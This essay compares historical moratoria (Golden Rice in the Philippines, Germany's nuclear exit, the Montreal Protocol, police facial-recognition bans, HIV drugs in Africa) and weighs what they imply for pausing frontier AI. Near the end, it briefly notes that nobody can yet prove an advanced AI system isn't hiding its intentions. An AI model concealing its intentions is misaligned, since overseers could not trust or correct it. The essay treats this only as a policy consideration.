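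In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Stone said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that the rice had failed in Philippine test plots and that its developers hadn't yet submitted it for approval. Activists had destroyed one plot in 2013, but he thought this probably made little difference. Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours genetically modified crops, points out that Stone cleared the activists of blame in an interview, not in his study. The study attributes the rice's problems to the difficulty of breeding the trait into varieties that grow well in the Philippines. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals, the developers applied for Philippine field trials only in February 2017, which supports Stone's claim that they hadn't yet sought approval.

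Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators assess each insertion of new genes separately, and each assessment is expensive, so breeders had to pick one insertion to cross into local varieties instead of trying many at once. The rice could therefore have been unready because of the rules, but this doesn't justify the 2002 date. Abi Olvera, who also blames the delay for many deaths, says in *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) that the current version of the rice was ready by 2005. Each year between 2002 and the true date reduces the undiscounted total by 204,000 healthy years.

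Olvera estimates that the delay to Golden Rice led to the deaths of about 106,000 children in 11 countries. If all the rice in those countries were Golden Rice, it would prevent about 14,000 deaths a year, three-quarters of them in India and only 130 in the Philippines. Those figures look high for recent years, since the Global Burden of Disease study attributed only about 17,000 deaths to vitamin A deficiency in 2021. Deaths were already falling before anyone could have planted the crop. Wu, Wesseler and colleagues, in *Allow Golden Rice to save lives*, estimate roughly 2 million deaths a year in the early 1990s and 266,200 at the start of the millennium.

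It is also uncertain how many of the neediest children would have eaten the rice. A 2020 study that Stone co-wrote found that many at-risk families have no land to grow it on and that most commercial farmers wouldn't plant it (Washington University in St. Louis, *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, 2020). Landless families could still buy it or receive it through feeding programmes. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippine shops sold it for about the price of ordinary rice, and that 97% of 694 households surveyed wanted to keep eating it. But Zagado and many of the co-authors work for the institutes that developed the crop, and their 2022–23 pilot reached only 1,305 of a targeted one million households.

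Philippine regulators approved commercial planting in 2021, the first in the world to do so, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after 14 opponents sued. The court cited conflicting scientific views and barred planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety and legal compliance. The state rice institute, PhilRice, appealed to the Supreme Court. The ban was still in force in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The developers, who had planned to reach 300,000 households this year, were still waiting for legal clearance in May 2026.

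The country still accepts other genetically modified crops. Its farmers grow modified corn on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists that opposes both kinds of rice, also says it is defending the poor. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, it warns that company-owned seeds could trap small farmers in debt, and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages. The worry about ownership doesn't fit Golden Rice well, because farmers may save its seed. Poverty does cause malnutrition, but higher wages may come too late for a child who is going blind now.

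Golden Rice therefore supports the distributive objection, though less strongly than the figure of 1.4 million suggests. It is fairly clear what would have happened in the Philippines since 2024 without the ban, because farmers had the seed and a permit to plant it. In India, where most of the estimated losses occurred, nobody knows when a good variety would have been ready.

### Germany's nuclear exit

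In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest nuclear reactors to close for three months. That summer, parliament made the closures permanent and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used data on individual power stations to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total social cost was $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths.

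On those figures, the closures would have to prevent an 11,000-death disaster every ten years to avert as many deaths as they caused. A group of UN agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most heavily exposed to its radiation.

The estimate's main weakness is its baseline. Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power by about 2022, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. Compared with the 2002 plan, her reversal closed some reactors several years early but hardly changed the final date. Supporters of the exit can also argue that it built political support for wind and solar power. By 2023, Germany was producing less electricity from coal than it had for decades. It could have burned less coal with the reactors running, but only if it had still built as many wind and solar farms. The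 estimate is therefore more reliable for the first years after 2011 than for the whole exit.

Jarvis and his colleagues didn't measure whether poor Germans were more likely to die. Their study is evidence that a precautionary stop can kill people whom nobody can identify, but not that those people were disadvantaged.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had released most of these chemicals, while people in poorer countries were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. An equal ban would have placed part of the burden of solving the problem on people who had no fridge, even though fridge owners had caused it.

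The Montreal Protocol gave most developing countries an extra ten years to meet its first limits. Later, stricter rules required rich countries to stop nearly all use of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 1990 governments also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory in India has to spend an extra $2 million on equipment that works without CFCs, the fund can cover it. Donor and recipient countries each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee, so neither group can run it alone. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to the fund, and eventually every UN member joined.

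Rich countries had good reason to pay, because much of the health benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which mainly affects fair-skinned people. Poorer countries also gained from fewer cataracts and less crop damage, but many of them had more urgent health problems.

It is clearer here than in the other cases what would have happened without the halt, because scientists can measure these chemicals in the air and calculate how much ozone they destroy. The halt was permanent from the beginning, and no one lost refrigeration for long because manufacturers found substitutes within a few years.

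The Montreal Protocol still hurt some patients. Asthma inhalers used CFCs, and governments could exempt them while companies developed alternatives. When the United States ended sales of the most common CFC inhalers in 2008, patients had to switch from cheap generic versions to patented ones. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that privately insured patients paid an average of $13.60 per prescription in 2004 and $25 just after the ban. People without insurance had to pay the full price, and the treaty's fund, which paid for factories in India, did not help them.

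### Police facial recognition

Campaigners sought these bans largely to protect minorities. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

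San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. Virginia effectively barred local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans partly reversed its ban the same year, citing violent crime. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had gotten around their cities' bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

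The bans on police facial recognition may also have harmed some of the people they were meant to protect. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be murdered. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities over time and found that homicide fell more where police adopted facial recognition, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. But cities that adopt it may differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on detectives. Nobody has a good count of the wrongful arrests the bans prevented, either, so both the harms and the benefits are harder to estimate here than for the other moratoria.

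The bans were at least narrow, since they stopped only one group of users from doing one thing. A blind person in San Francisco, for example, could still use an app that recognises friends' faces.

### HIV drugs in Africa

Drug combinations that control HIV became available in 1996, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year. Treatment cost at least $10,000 per patient a year, far more than most Africans or their governments could pay. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it.

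High prices, not a moratorium, delayed HIV treatment in Africa. Patents kept those prices high, and 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a law that would have let it obtain cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in 2001, the same year the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient a year. Large donor programmes followed, and within a decade millions of Africans were on treatment.

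South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government also restricted the use of a donated drug that protects babies from infection. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa failed to provide treatment, a loss of about 2.2 million years of life. This estimate is firmer than the one for Golden Rice in India because the drugs already worked and Chigwedere's team based its comparison partly on what neighbouring Botswana and Namibia had achieved.

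Suppose a pause in research had delayed the drugs from 1996 to 1998. Americans would have lost two years of treatment. Africans would have lost almost nothing at first, since hardly any of them could get the drugs in those years. But they would have lost two years of treatment later if Cipla's offer and the donor programmes had also been delayed by two years. That might well have happened, because activists could hardly have campaigned for cheap versions of drugs that didn't exist. When access lags this long, the harm from a pause can be easy to miss because it comes years later.

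### Do temporary bans end?

Opponents of a pause often fear that a short stop would become permanent. The record is mixed.

| Stop | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combine DNA from different species, 1974 | Until scientists had met to discuss the risks | Scientists resumed in 1975 under safety rules |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year at first | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
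| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | Review by 1990 | Still in force, though a few countries hunt anyway |
| Approval of new modified crops in the European Union, 1998 | None stated | Approvals resumed in 2004, after other countries brought a trade complaint |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Three months | Became permanent |
| US funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Until officials had a new policy | Funding resumed in 2017 |
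| Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police, 2020 | One year | Amazon extended the stop indefinitely in 2021 |

These are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, so we can't infer from them how often temporary bans end. But none of these moratoria with a set end date ended on time. The two research pauses ended once scientists or officials had written the awaited rules. In both cases, influential researchers wanted to return to work.

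An AI pause would resemble the research pauses in this respect, since rich companies would press to end it. But the conditions for lifting the data-centre and civil-society moratoria could take much longer to meet. Nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a regulator who demanded full certainty could keep a pause going for decades. The Philippine court applied a test that no crop could pass when it faulted Golden Rice for a lack of "full scientific certainty".

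### What decided the outcome

Poor people did best where they could get a substitute. Indians could buy refrigerators without CFCs, but a child in the Philippines whose family couldn't afford vegetables might have no good source of vitamin A besides Golden Rice. By the same reasoning, a training pause would do less harm to someone who can use an existing model for homework than to someone who needs a cure that only a better model could find.

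Money mattered nearly as much. The Multilateral Fund made the CFC ban affordable for poor countries, and donors eventually made HIV drugs affordable with no ban involved. Slowing frontier AI while paying for wider access would copy the Multilateral Fund. But in 1990 China and India could refuse to join the treaty and wreck it by making CFCs themselves. Most poor countries can't build frontier AI, so they may have much less to bargain with.

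Whether the people who stood to lose had a say also mattered. Developing countries held half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. Children with vitamin A deficiency had no say in the Philippine court case, and people who died early from German coal smoke never knew that the nuclear closures had affected them. The future patients whom an AI pause might harm are equally hard to identify, but so are the future victims of an AI disaster, which means the difficulty doesn't clearly favour either side.

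The comparison with AI has limits. The ozone treaty could exempt inhalers because an inhaler is a separate product. Governments can't easily exempt medicine from a limit on frontier training, since the same model might design drugs and help criminals hack hospitals. Enforcement would also be different. In 2018 scientists detected illegal CFC production from air samples, and they traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, though it needs a lot of chips and electricity.

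AI could also advance suddenly when a pause ended, as Bostrom warns, whereas rice doesn't improve while a court blocks its planting. If poor countries had the weakest defences by then, the sudden advance could hurt them more than the pause had.

The most important difference is the stakes. Even the harshest critics of Golden Rice don't expect it to cause human extinction, and a reactor accident in Germany would have left most of the world unharmed. Of these cases, only the loss of the ozone layer threatened the whole planet, and scientists could measure that damage as it happened. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent will think that avoiding it easily justifies 1,100 deaths a year, while those who think the chance is negligible will see a pause as Germany's mistake repeated on a much larger scale.
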